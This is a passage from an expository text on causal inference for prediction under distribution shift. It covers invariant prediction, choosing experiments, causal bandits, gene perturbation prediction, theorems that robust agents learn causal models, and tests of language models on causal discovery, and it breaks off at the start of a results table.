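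The tunnel's designers provide partial information about its causal graph. Taken at face value, this information suggests that the sensors have only the lamp in common. The stable blanket would then be the three colour settings, and the sensors at the second position would add nothing.

That graph is probably wrong. If it were right, neighbouring sensors of the same type would be independent given the colour settings. Kühne and colleagues tested four such pairs in each of the three training environments, with 10,000 observations per environment. They rejected independence in 10 of the 12 cases with a p-value below 0.001, and for all four pairs on the pooled data. They suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. If so, the second pair of sensors is informative about the first and the follower cannot change it, so it is worth including.

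They then compared the graphs with a data-driven method, stabilized classification, which is a version of stabilized regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It searched all 128 subsets of the seven features, using data from the three training environments, and matched the predictor based on the corrected graph without using a graph. Someone who relied on the first graph would have discarded two useful sensors.

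This is good evidence that a forecaster can do without a full causal graph, and that using a graph from an expert source can be worse than using none. The method also worked when changes were larger than those in training, and even when they were in a different direction.

But it still relied on a causal assumption. It assumes that a set of features that was invariant in training will stay invariant after deployment, and Kühne and colleagues point out that even unlimited training data can't guarantee this. In the tunnel the assumption held by design, because the training environments varied the same LED and filter that the follower could later use. If the follower had also been able to put a lamp over the second pair of sensors, every test on the training data would have given the same result, but relying on those sensors would have made the predictions vulnerable.

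The pattern of the training changes matters as well as their location, as it did for the two tests whose errors cancelled at the training hospitals. In another example by Kühne and colleagues, a drift $\delta$ affects two gauges equally in training:

$$X_1 := Y + \delta + N_1, \qquad X_2 := \delta + N_2.$$

The drift cancels in the difference between the gauges, so with all variances equal to 1, the predictor $(X_1 - X_2)/3$ has an error of 0.67 in every training environment, against 1 for a constant. It would pass a test of invariance however much data the forecaster had. If the gauges later drift apart by $d$, its error is $0.67 + d^2/9$, and the constant is better once $d$ exceeds about 1.73. A search over subsets of the original features would not have accepted this combination, because it can only include or exclude each gauge. The forecaster has to know why the gauges drifted together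 to tell whether the combination is safe. A shared power supply would keep them in step, but they could drift apart later if they had only moved together because a technician happened to adjust both on the same day.

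## Choosing which interventions to test

An experiment can often provide the causal knowledge needed for a decision. But some experiments can't help answer the question, however many people take part, because the competing explanations all predict the same result. Finding an experiment for which they predict different results requires at least a provisional causal model of each explanation.

### One experiment that settles the question

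In the hospital model, two invariant sets remain after the average risk $a$ and the calibration error $c$ have both varied: $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$. They leave open whether the marker that the reliable test measures is an effect of the disease or one of its causes. In the original equations it is an effect. A rival model makes it a cause:

$$
\begin{aligned}
X_1 &:= a + N_1\\
X_3 &:= X_1 + N_3', && \text{with noise variance } 2\\
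Y &:= \tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_3 + N_Y', && \text{with noise variance } \tfrac12\\
X_2 &:= Y + c + N_2
\end{aligned}
$$

If all the noise is normal, the two models imply the same joint distribution for every value of $a$ and $c$, so data from more hospitals of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Even a perfect randomised trial of a treatment for the risk factor could not distinguish them, because the risk factor's total effect is 1 in both models. In the rival model, half of that effect is direct and half passes through the marker.

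| Experiment | Change in disease if the marker is an effect | Change in disease if the marker is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the risk factor by 1 | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Recalibrate the machine for $X_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the marker by 1 | 0 | $-0.5$ |

Shifting $X_2$ again therefore rules out neither invariant set, but shifting $X_3$ always rules out one. Suppose everyone takes the drug from the earlier example, which lowers the marker by 1 by clearing it from the blood. If the marker is an effect, the forecast from $\{X_1, X_3\}$ falls by half a point but the disease does not, so that set fails the invariance test. If the marker is a cause, that forecast stays correct and $\{X_1\}$ fails instead.

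This experiment can be small. If the training hospitals have already provided a precise estimate of the pair's forecast, 25 patients on the drug are enough to detect an error of half a point about 94% of the time. The drug has to change the marker itself, though. A new reagent would change only the reading, which could not affect the disease in either model. (The experiment also can't show that the disease causes the marker. If a hidden common cause linked them instead, lowering the marker would leave the disease unchanged too.)

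The experiment is worth running mainly for someone who is considering a drug that lowers the marker. Both models give the same forecast as long as nothing disturbs the marker, but they predict different benefits from such a drug.

### Active invariant causal prediction

With many features, nobody can write out all the rival models by hand. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, use the list of accepted sets to choose the next experiment instead. They assume that no experiment acts directly on the outcome. As in the construction of the stable blanket, an intervention on a child of the outcome then rules out every set that contains the child or any of its descendants. They also prove the following about sets that separate the outcome from the interventions in the causal graph:

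- Once someone has intervened on a causal parent of the outcome, every invariant set contains that parent.
- The empty set is invariant exactly when no intervention has acted upstream of the outcome.
- Anything upstream of the outcome belongs to at least half of the invariant sets.

The last result holds because adding an upstream variable to an invariant set always leaves it invariant. Each invariant set without the variable can therefore be paired with one that adds it. A variable that appears in fewer than half of the invariant sets cannot be a cause, but one that appears in more than half is not necessarily a cause.

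The procedure starts with a sample from the undisturbed system and treats every subset of features as a candidate. It then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds, $T$:

1. Choose a feature, intervene on it, and add the results as a new environment.
2. Run invariant causal prediction on the remaining candidates to update the list of causes. Sets that failed earlier need no new test, because adding an environment cannot make an unstable set stable.
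3. Use the surviving sets to narrow down the next target.

The test now runs $T$ times, so each round uses a significance level of $\alpha/T$. This preserves the original guarantee against false causes, whichever experiments the policy chooses.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml propose three filters for choosing the intervention target, to be used alone or together. The Markov filter keeps only features in the outcome's estimated Markov blanket, because the blanket contains all the outcome's parents. The ratio filter skips, for that round, any feature that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets. The empty-set filter compares the outcome's distribution in the latest experiment with its distribution in the undisturbed system, and if they match, it permanently drops the feature that the experiment changed. All policies also skip causes already identified and pick at random from the remaining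 features.

In the hospital model, the ratio filter would correctly select the reliable test for intervention, because it is the only feature in exactly one of the two accepted sets. The filter excludes the risk factor, which is in both sets and so is already identified, and the badly calibrated test, which is in neither. A random choice among the three features would pick the reliable test only a third of the time.

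Gamella and Heinze-Deml tested the policies on random linear models. On 1,000 models of 15 variables with unlimited data, the Markov and ratio filters together found the causes in the fewest experiments. They then simulated 300 models of 12 variables with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per experiment. Most of the policies beat random choice in the early rounds, and their advantage was greater with larger samples. The empty-set filter was the most dependable.

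Over many rounds, however, random choice was the most robust. If the estimated Markov blanket misses a parent, a policy that relies on the blanket keeps repeating uninformative experiments, whereas random choice eventually intervenes on every feature. The filters are therefore most useful when only a few experiments are possible, each with a reasonably large sample.

They also compared their method with ABCD, a Bayesian method that chooses experiments using probabilities over whole graphs. Both methods had 1,000 observations of the undisturbed system and 10 from each experiment. ABCD came closer to the true set of causes in the first few rounds, but it included false causes and never fully corrected this error. Active invariant causal prediction often returned no causes at first, then approached the correct set over 50 rounds while keeping its error guarantee. Someone who must act after three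 experiments might prefer ABCD if a false cause would do little harm.

### How many experiments a whole graph takes

Finding the causes of one outcome is a smaller task than learning every arrow in a graph. For the larger task, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments are enough for $N$ variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, the answer is $N - 1$ for more than two variables. If an experiment may randomise any number of variables independently, it is

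$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Twenty variables need 19 experiments of the one-at-a-time kind but only five of the other, and a thousand variables need 999 or ten. In the worst case, no cleverer strategy manages with fewer.

The proof proceeds one pair of variables at a time. Randomising a variable removes the arrows pointing into it but keeps those pointing out of it. If an experiment randomises $V$ but not $W$, and the two remain associated whatever else one conditions on, then $V$ directly causes $W$. Otherwise, either the arrow runs from $W$ to $V$ or there is no arrow between them. An experiment that randomises only $W$, or neither variable, distinguishes these two possibilities. Randomising both at once gives no information about the pair.

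Every pair of variables needs an experiment that randomises exactly one of the two. One can arrange this by numbering the variables in binary and running one experiment for each digit position, randomising the variables that have a 1 there. Eight variables, for example, have the labels 000 to 111. Any two labels differ in at least one position, so three experiments cover every pair. Observing the undisturbed system once resolves the remaining ambiguity, which makes four experiments in total, counting the observation.

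When an experiment can randomise at most $k$ variables, with $k$ below half of $N$, the number becomes

$$\frac{N}{k} - 1 + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

For 64 variables and $k = 8$ this is 19, compared with 63 for one variable at a time and seven without a limit.

These numbers apply when there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection of the sample. Every variable must also be one that can be randomised, which a disease cannot be, and each experiment must reveal without error which variables are independent. Real experiments have limited samples, and randomising half of the variables adds variation that can hide a weak effect. Eberhardt and colleagues present the bounds as a standard for judging practical strategies. Prior knowledge can further reduce the number of experiments needed. In the hospital example, one experiment was enough because the earlier data had left only one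 arrow in question.

### When the aim is the best outcome

Someone who wants the best result may not need the graph for its own sake. Finding the best intervention is then a bandit problem, which means choosing repeatedly among options whose average results are unknown, and balancing trying new ones against using the best so far. In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) study this problem when the options are interventions on a known causal graph. They show that the graph alone can rule out some interventions, and that not intervening on a variable can be better than setting it to any value.

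Their smallest example fits a medical story. Patients come in two equally common types, $U = 0$ and $U = 1$, which doctors recognise but nobody records. The doctor's prescription is $Z$, the drug the patient takes is $X$, and $Y = 1$ means recovery:

$$Z := 1 - U, \qquad X := Z, \qquad Y := \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } X \ne U\\ 0 & \text{if } X = U.\end{cases}$$

If nobody intervenes, every patient gets the drug that suits them and recovers. If an administrator gives everyone drug 0, only patients of type 1 recover, and if everyone gets drug 1, only those of type 0 do, so the recovery rate is 50% either way. A programme that always sets both the prescription and the drug cannot do better than 50%, even after a million patients, because its options don't include the best one, which is to leave the doctors alone.

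Each variable can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives nine possible interventions. The graph excludes six of them. Once someone sets the drug, the prescription has no further influence, so setting both is redundant. Setting only the prescription is never better than the best choice of drug, because its result is an average over drugs:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(Z=z)] = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{do}(z))\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X=x)] \;\le\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X=x)].$$

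Three options remain: do nothing, give everyone drug 0, or give everyone drug 1. The graph cannot rank these. If the outcome were a health score $Y := X + U$ instead, doing nothing would give an average of 1 and setting $X = 1$ would give 1.5. So an experiment is still necessary, but it needs three arms instead of nine. (Recording the patient's type would make a better option possible, a rule that chooses the drug by type.)

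If the outcome shares no hidden cause with anything upstream of it, only interventions that set all of its causal parents are worth testing. In the hospital model, the only parent is the risk factor. If the marker might also be a cause, as in the rival model, the intervention has to set it as well. A wrong graph could therefore exclude the best option, and further testing of the remaining options would not reveal the mistake.

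Lee and Bareinboim simulated three problems, each 300 times. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In the largest problem, with five variables to set, the results after 10,000 rounds of a standard learning algorithm were:

| Options considered | Number of options | Regret | Chose the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the graph leaves open | 16 | 91 | 99% |
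| Every possible intervention | 243 | 1,469 | 85% |
| Setting all variables at once | 32 | 2,785 | 0% |

Setting everything at once also never found the best option in a smaller problem with hidden confounding. It worked in the problem without hidden confounders, but more slowly than testing only the parents. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the method to several outcomes. As with one outcome, it drops any variable that can no longer affect the outcomes once the intervention's other variables are set.

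### Why not test everything?

This planning is not always necessary, because randomisation identifies effects without a causal graph. A company choosing between two website layouts can show each to half of its visitors and keep the better one. This is the right approach when there are few options, each is cheap to test and results arrive quickly, provided that "change nothing" is one of the options.

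The approach becomes impractical when options can be combined. Twenty on/off variables have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, so testing each on one patient would require more than a million patients. If each variable can be set on, set off or left alone, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

A common compromise is to randomise all 20 variables independently, so that each person receives a random combination. With 400 people, comparing those who had a variable on with those who had it off estimates its average effect with a standard error of about a tenth of a standard deviation. But these 20 averages identify the best combination only if the effects are roughly additive. That is an assumption about how the outcome arises, and an interaction between any of the 190 pairs of variables could violate it. The design also sets every variable for every person, so it would miss the best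 option in the example with the doctors, which was to leave the variable alone.

Structural assumptions can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022) assume a known graph in which each variable has two possible linear mechanisms, one natural and one altered. With twenty variables, there are 40 mechanisms to learn, and these determine the results of all the million or so combinations of interventions. The upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of variables, but it also grows steeply with the length of the longest causal path. These results depend on the equations being linear and the graph being correct.

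### Predicting gene experiments before running them

Biologists face this problem when they use Perturb-seq, a technique for turning genes up or down in individual cells and measuring how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. One such dataset covers roughly 19,000 genes, which form about 186 million pairs. Experiments on combinations remain prohibitively expensive, according to *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (2026). If a model could predict the results, biologists could use it to choose the few experiments worth running.

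Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large collections of cells. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. Each model learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. For comparison, an additive baseline predicted that the effects of two genes would simply add up,

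$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the measured activities after altering one gene and $y_0$ is the activity in untouched cells. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. For most genes, three of them predicted the same activity whichever genes the experimenters had altered.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions of the effects of altering single genes that no training experiment had altered. None of the deep models consistently beat a linear model, or even the average result of the training experiments. The best predictor was a linear model trained on experiments on another type of cell. Data from earlier experiments helped much more than data from large collections of undisturbed cells, as one would expect if observational data leave many questions about interventions unanswered.

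Other comparisons had similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a simple baseline beat the leading deep models, and *Systema* (2025) found that averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. Results from 2026 are more mixed. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, review a benchmark of 27 methods on 29 datasets, in which the ranking depended on what the methods had to predict, such as new genes or new cell types. They also describe TxPert, a model published in May 2026 that uses a graph of known relations between genes and beats the additive baseline on new combinations. The graph records which genes are related but has no equations for how one affects another.

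Explicit causal methods try to learn which genes regulate which. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 methods on two datasets of about 163,000 cells each, with experiments on 622 and 383 genes. Nobody knows the true regulatory network, so the researchers checked whether altering one gene changed the genes that a method placed downstream of it. Methods that used the experimental data did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, and simple non-causal methods ranked at or near the top. Most of the causal methods could not handle all the genes at once and had to work on small groups, so any gene outside a group could be a hidden confounder.

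In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) found that a simple ranking can outperform causal methods on larger, noisier datasets. On simulated data from ten genes without measurement noise, two causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mean Difference, which just ranks genes by how much their average activity changes in an experiment, scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic noise, Mean Difference did best. It also scored highest on real data from melanoma cells. Only some methods could analyse all 221 genes in that dataset, and no two of their networks shared more than 4.8% of the arrows found by either.

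The scores on real data somewhat favour Mean Difference because they count any change after an experiment, whether the effect is direct or passes through other genes. A method that correctly separated direct from indirect effects would score little better for doing so. But the networks disagree almost completely, which is a problem under any scoring rule because at most one of them can be right.

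Some results on predicting with causal structure are encouraging. Liu, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Learning genetic perturbation effects with variational causal inference*, argue that causal models based on gene networks have more potential than deep learning to extrapolate to new experiments. Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, built a model with explicit equations for how genes influence one another over time. Stańczak and Niazi report that it predicted unseen combinations of perturbations more accurately than established approaches. But they found no study that compares a model with biological equations fixed in advance to an equally large model without them, so the improvement could come from some other part of the design.

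Explicit causal structure works well in clean simulations and may have started to help with real cells, but the evidence for a general advantage is still weak. Data from earlier interventions help more reliably, even in a very simple model.

A laboratory looking for interactions between genes can start with the pairs whose single effects have the largest sums, until a model predicts interactions better than this rule does. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found departures from additivity in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. No deep model predicted these departures better than a baseline that assumes altering a pair changes nothing, which predicts a departure wherever the two single effects have a large sum.

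## Does reliable behaviour under many changes require a causal model?

A forecaster can prepare for a few kinds of change without knowing what causes what. This gets harder as the number of kinds grows, and in the limit it is impossible. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents, which are people or programs that make decisions in pursuit of a goal. It proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough family of interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. This is the strongest argument that predicting under new conditions and predicting the effects of actions are the same problem. How much it matters in practice depends on how large the family of interventions has to be.

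### Regret and the three theorems

The agent observes some variables, makes a decision $D$ and receives a utility $U$, which depends on the decision and on the environment. Forecasting is a special case, in which the decision is the forecast and the utility is minus the error. A policy $\pi$ gives a decision for each possible observation. Its regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

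$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

In the hospital model, the stable pair has an error of $1/2$, while a forecaster who knows every machine's calibration error has an error of $1/3$, so the stable pair's regret is $1/6$.

Richens and Everitt describe changes to the environment as local interventions. These alter a variable by a rule that depends only on the variable's own value, such as fixing it, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture carries out one of several local interventions, each with a fixed probability. Write $\Sigma$ for the set of all mixtures on all the environment's variables, $\pi_\sigma$ for the agent's policy under the mixture $\sigma$, and $G$ and $P$ for the causal graph and the probabilities that go with it. The three theorems are then:

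1. The best policies under all the mixtures, $\{\pi^*_\sigma\}_{\sigma \in \Sigma}$, determine $G$ and $P$ for every variable upstream of the utility.
2. If the regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture, the policies determine an approximate model $P'$ with
$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$
where $pa_i$ are the values of the parents of variable $i$. The error bound $\gamma$ is zero at $\delta = 0$ and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.
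3. Conversely, a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small $\epsilon$ is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly in $\epsilon$.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments, in the same mathematical sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. An exception would be an environment where one variable affects only the spread of another, and the utility depends only on the second variable's average. The best decision would then never depend on the first variable, so nobody could detect its effect from the decisions.

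### Reading the graph off the decisions

In a simpler version of the hospital example, half of the patients have a risk factor, $X = 1$. The disease, $Y = 1$, affects 90% of patients with the risk factor and 30% of those without it. A doctor has to guess whether a patient is ill without examining them, and the utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. (Ceriscioli and Mohan use the same conditional probabilities for a slightly different problem in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.) An outsider knows none of these figures and wants to learn whether the risk factor causes the disease. The outsider can describe interventions to the doctor, but sees only the doctor's guesses.

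Suppose first that someone removes the risk factor from every patient. If it causes the disease, 70% of patients are now healthy, and the doctor guesses "healthy". That guess reveals only that at least half are healthy. To get the exact figure, the outsider describes a mixture: with probability $q$ someone removes the risk factor, and otherwise someone gives every patient the disease. The guess "healthy" is then right with probability $0.7q$, and "ill" with probability $0.3q + (1 - q)$. The two are equal at $q = 5/7$, which is where the doctor switches. An outsider who observes the switching point can calculate

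$$P(Y = 0 \mid \text{do}(X = 0)) = \frac{1}{2q} = 0.7.$$

Next, the outsider describes a mixture of giving everyone the risk factor and curing everyone of the disease. The doctor switches at $q = 5/9$, so 90% of patients would be ill if they all had the risk factor. Since the two interventions on the risk factor lead to different rates of disease, the risk factor must influence the disease.

If the disease caused the risk factor instead, with the same joint distribution, 60% of patients would be ill whichever way the risk factor was set. In both cases the doctor would guess "ill" and switch at $q = 5/6$. So the doctor's decisions distinguish two models that no amount of observational data could tell apart.

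With more variables, the outsider starts with those that enter the utility directly, then works back through their causes one step at a time. When testing whether one variable directly causes another, the outsider fixes the remaining variables, except those that carry the effect to the decision or the utility. The procedure requires a list of the variables and full knowledge of the utility function.

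Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They simulated an imperfect agent that chose at random whenever the worse decision was still within the regret bound. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for a random guess at the arrow's direction.

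The procedure recovers the graph even from a fairly error-prone agent, which is encouraging. But Richens and Everitt calculated the agent's decisions from the true environment and then added mistakes. The simulation therefore tests how well the procedure can extract a causal model, and provides no evidence about whether systems trained on data contain one.

### A few changes or all of them

The family of interventions is large because it must include interventions on every variable upstream of the utility, even those the agent never observes. If there are ten yes-or-no variables, and each can be left alone, flipped, or fixed at either value, there are $4^{10}$ combinations, or more than a million, without counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller family would still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

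The hospital model shows that even the best possible predictions across a smaller family of changes may not be enough to identify the direction of causation. With normal noise, the rival model from the previous section, in which the marker causes the disease, fits the same data for every average risk $a$ and calibration error $c$. The best predictions for all these values are therefore the same under either model.

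The set of changes could also include the drug that lowers the marker by 1. If the marker is an effect, a forecaster who knows about the drug should add the 1 back and predict $(X_1 + X_3 + 1)/2$. If the marker is a cause, the prediction should stay at $(X_1 + X_3)/2$. Forecasting well under this larger set of changes therefore requires knowing whether the marker is a cause or an effect.

The theorems are therefore compatible with the results of the sixteen real prediction tasks, in which models that used every available feature succeeded. Each task had only one new environment, far fewer than the theorems assume, so we can't infer from this success whether the models had learned any causes.

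### Who tells the agent what has changed?

The theorems assume that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment, and must judge the patients' risk without trial and error. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that this assumption is unnatural, since real agents have to find out through their own senses what has changed.

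Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection. They argue that adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. The logic is sound, but near-zero regret, which the theorems assume, is also harder to achieve when the shift is unknown. They also assume that no single policy is best in every environment. An agent that is not told about a shift and can't detect it has to keep the same policy, so it can't have near-zero regret in every environment. The theorems therefore apply to systems that adapt, not to a fixed formula like the stable pair.

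An agent might also infer which shift has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state of the world and the shift that may have occurred, and uses this distribution to plan. Because the planner represents shifts as interventions on a causal model, it illustrates how useful such a model is but does not test whether an agent could manage without one.

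The assumption that the best policy depends on the environment rules out trivial cases. If one drug were best for every patient under all conditions, a doctor who always prescribed it would have zero regret without knowing anything about causes.

### When the decision changes the environment

Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision does not affect any part of the environment that matters for the utility. This holds for carrying an umbrella, which does not affect the rain, but not for a rain dance, which is meant to cause it. Their theorems therefore cover forecasts and diagnoses but not treatments.

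*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without this assumption. In one example, a program controls a lawn sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and the utility rewards wet grass but penalises using the sprinkler. The program's decision again switches at certain mixtures of interventions, and an outsider can calculate probabilities from these switching points.

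In the workshop version of their work, the outsider must already know which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. For the sprinkler, the outsider must know how watering and rain wet the grass, and can then learn how likely rain is in each month. So the procedure takes as input the direct effect of the action, which is what anyone deciding whether to act most wants to know. The agent may well know this effect too, but the procedure doesn't show that it does. This version also requires perfectly optimal policies, and in the worst case the procedure's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

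The procedure extends to sequential decisions and to several agents at once. With several agents, one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model, from which an outsider can derive the best policies for the others. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove a related result that varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. If the environment can be reset and a history repeated, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a predictive model of what it will observe.

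### What the agent has learned

Saying that such an agent "has learned a causal model" means that its policy contains the same information as a causal model. Richens and Everitt call the two "informationally equivalent", meaning that any question one can answer from the causal model, one can also answer from the policy. A table listing the best decision for every observation and every intervention would contain this information, even though it has no graph or equations.

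The theorems therefore don't imply that a trained network stores a causal graph, or that the agent could explain its environment or pursue a different goal in it. Someone who extracted the model could work out the best policy for a new goal, but the agent might not be able to. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires understanding, but they define understanding as having learned a causal model in this sense, which is much weaker than the usual meaning.

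An explicit causal graph may still help when information is missing. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned simulators with and without one. When both had access to the full state and matched training data, the simulator without a graph predicted just as well under new conditions. The correct graph limited the growth of errors when part of the state was hidden, and also helped when the environment's layout changed.

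### Can passive training produce a causal model?

The theorems describe what a robust agent must have learned, but not how it could have learned it. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the direction of the causal arrows, no training method can produce the robust agent from those data alone. This is a concern when people choose actions using systems that learned passively, by minimising average prediction error on a fixed dataset.

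Suppose that people wearing shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy days. The data include clothing and purchases, but not the weather. In a hot city, 90% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, so they buy ice cream on 82% of those days. In a cooler city, only half of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, so the figure is 50%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both cities predicts 66%, which is wrong for each. More data from the same two cities won't correct this unless the data also include the city.

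The error gets worse when the model chooses actions. A shop that handed out free shorts on the model's advice would sell no extra ice cream, and it would create conditions absent from the training data. A similar problem arises when a language model continues a text that it has partly written itself. In training, every earlier sentence came from a human who may have known more than the model, so each sentence was evidence. If the model also treats its own wrong guess as evidence, it makes further errors based on that guess.

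The first of several replies is that text, unlike an ordinary passive record, contains reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what. Humans also get most of their scientific knowledge from books, without running the trials themselves. This seems to me the best reply, and it is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns purely observational data. The reply leaves open whether a model that can repeat a causal explanation also uses it when making a decision.

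A second reply is that a large network can infer what the record leaves out. Sunscreen, sunglasses and crowded beaches all point to sunny weather, and with enough such clues the shorts add nothing to the prediction. But many hypotheses about hidden variables may fit the same record, and without interventions or labels the network may settle on the wrong one. Some people make the plausible but speculative argument that the network will learn the true causal structure because it is the most compact explanation of a large and varied dataset.

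Further training might also correct the mistakes. There is some evidence that networks which rely on misleading features have also learned the reliable ones, so that retraining only the last layer is enough to change which features they use. But if the new training also minimises average error on passively collected data, the network may learn the misleading correlations in that data instead. Letting the network act and observe the results would address the problem more directly, but it might make harmful mistakes while learning.

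So passive training can't guarantee a correct causal model. A system trained on text may still have learned much of one, but we can only find out how much by testing it.

### Tests of language models

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find out by experiment why a simulated system is failing. The system might be a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. It has about 25 controls, and a model can run 15 experiments before recommending a repair. The names and units are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so a model can't rely on what it has read about such systems.

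A repair counts as successful if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. For full acceptance, the model must also give a largely correct account of the causes. The three strongest of the twelve models did as follows:

| Model | Successful repair | Successful repair and correct account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 17% |

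(The first column averages the published rates for nine types of causal structure. It covers all 540 test systems for Claude Opus 5.5, and the remaining figures come from a set of 54.) When Claude Opus 5.5 repaired a system, its explanation of the causes failed the check about half the time. Repairing one system once does not require a full causal model, just as continuing to work after one shift does not.

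No model reliably repaired a system with two independent causes of failure. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 6% of cases and the other two in 2% or fewer. All three did equally badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. Models that found a working repair in an experiment almost always recommended it, so the main difficulty was choosing what to test. Some failures may be due to poor record-keeping, since a model could access its earlier results only by reading its own notes or reanalysing the stored data.

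The models did much better when the question specified which effect to estimate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 such questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% correctly, although it almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, answered only 62% correctly. On a broader set of causal questions and decisions, its score ranged from 41% to 77% depending on the software that organised its work, so such scores partly reflect that software. The best current models can evidently use experimental data to answer a causal question, but they are still unreliable at working out the causes in an unfamiliar system by themselves.

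In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that the usual training methods face a fundamental limit. Their theorem covers networks whose internal features barely change during training. Such a network scores its input by a fixed measure of similarity, so two nearly identical descriptions must get nearly identical scores, even if the causal graphs behind them require opposite answers. To avoid this limit, they ask a language model yes-or-no questions about interventions and use a separate program to update the probabilities of the candidate graphs.

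This is weak evidence of a limit on language models in general. Networks can change their internal features a great deal in training, and Roy and Parbhoo report that an older fine-tuned model scored 92 out of 100 on the original version of their test. One of their main examples contrasts the chain $V_1 \rightarrow V_2 \rightarrow V_3$ with the fork $V_1 \leftarrow V_2 \rightarrow V_3$. These imply the same independences, so no method could distinguish them from independences alone. The guarantee for their remedy also assumes that the language model answers questions about interventions correctly more than half the time, which is partly what is in doubt. In their new, larger test, the correct answer is always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get full marks.

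### Predicting when a language model will be right

Even if a language model represents the world unreliably, its users can study what causes its answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether studying these causes helps predict when the model will respond correctly to an unfamiliar kind of input. The causal model here describes the network's computation rather than the world.

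One of their tasks is to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had identified the intermediate steps a network computes to reach its answer. To locate a step, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the proposed mechanism implies. Copying the activity is an intervention in the same sense as do($X = x$).

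Huang and colleagues then used the located step to predict whether the network's answers to new inputs were correct. In this method, which they call counterfactual simulation, they copied the step's value from the run on a new input into runs on familiar inputs that the network had handled correctly. If the resulting answers fitted the mechanism, they predicted that the network's answer to the new input was correct. They compared the method with the network's own confidence and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict correctness from internal activity. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance, for the price task and for a task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

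| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | People, familiar | People, new language |
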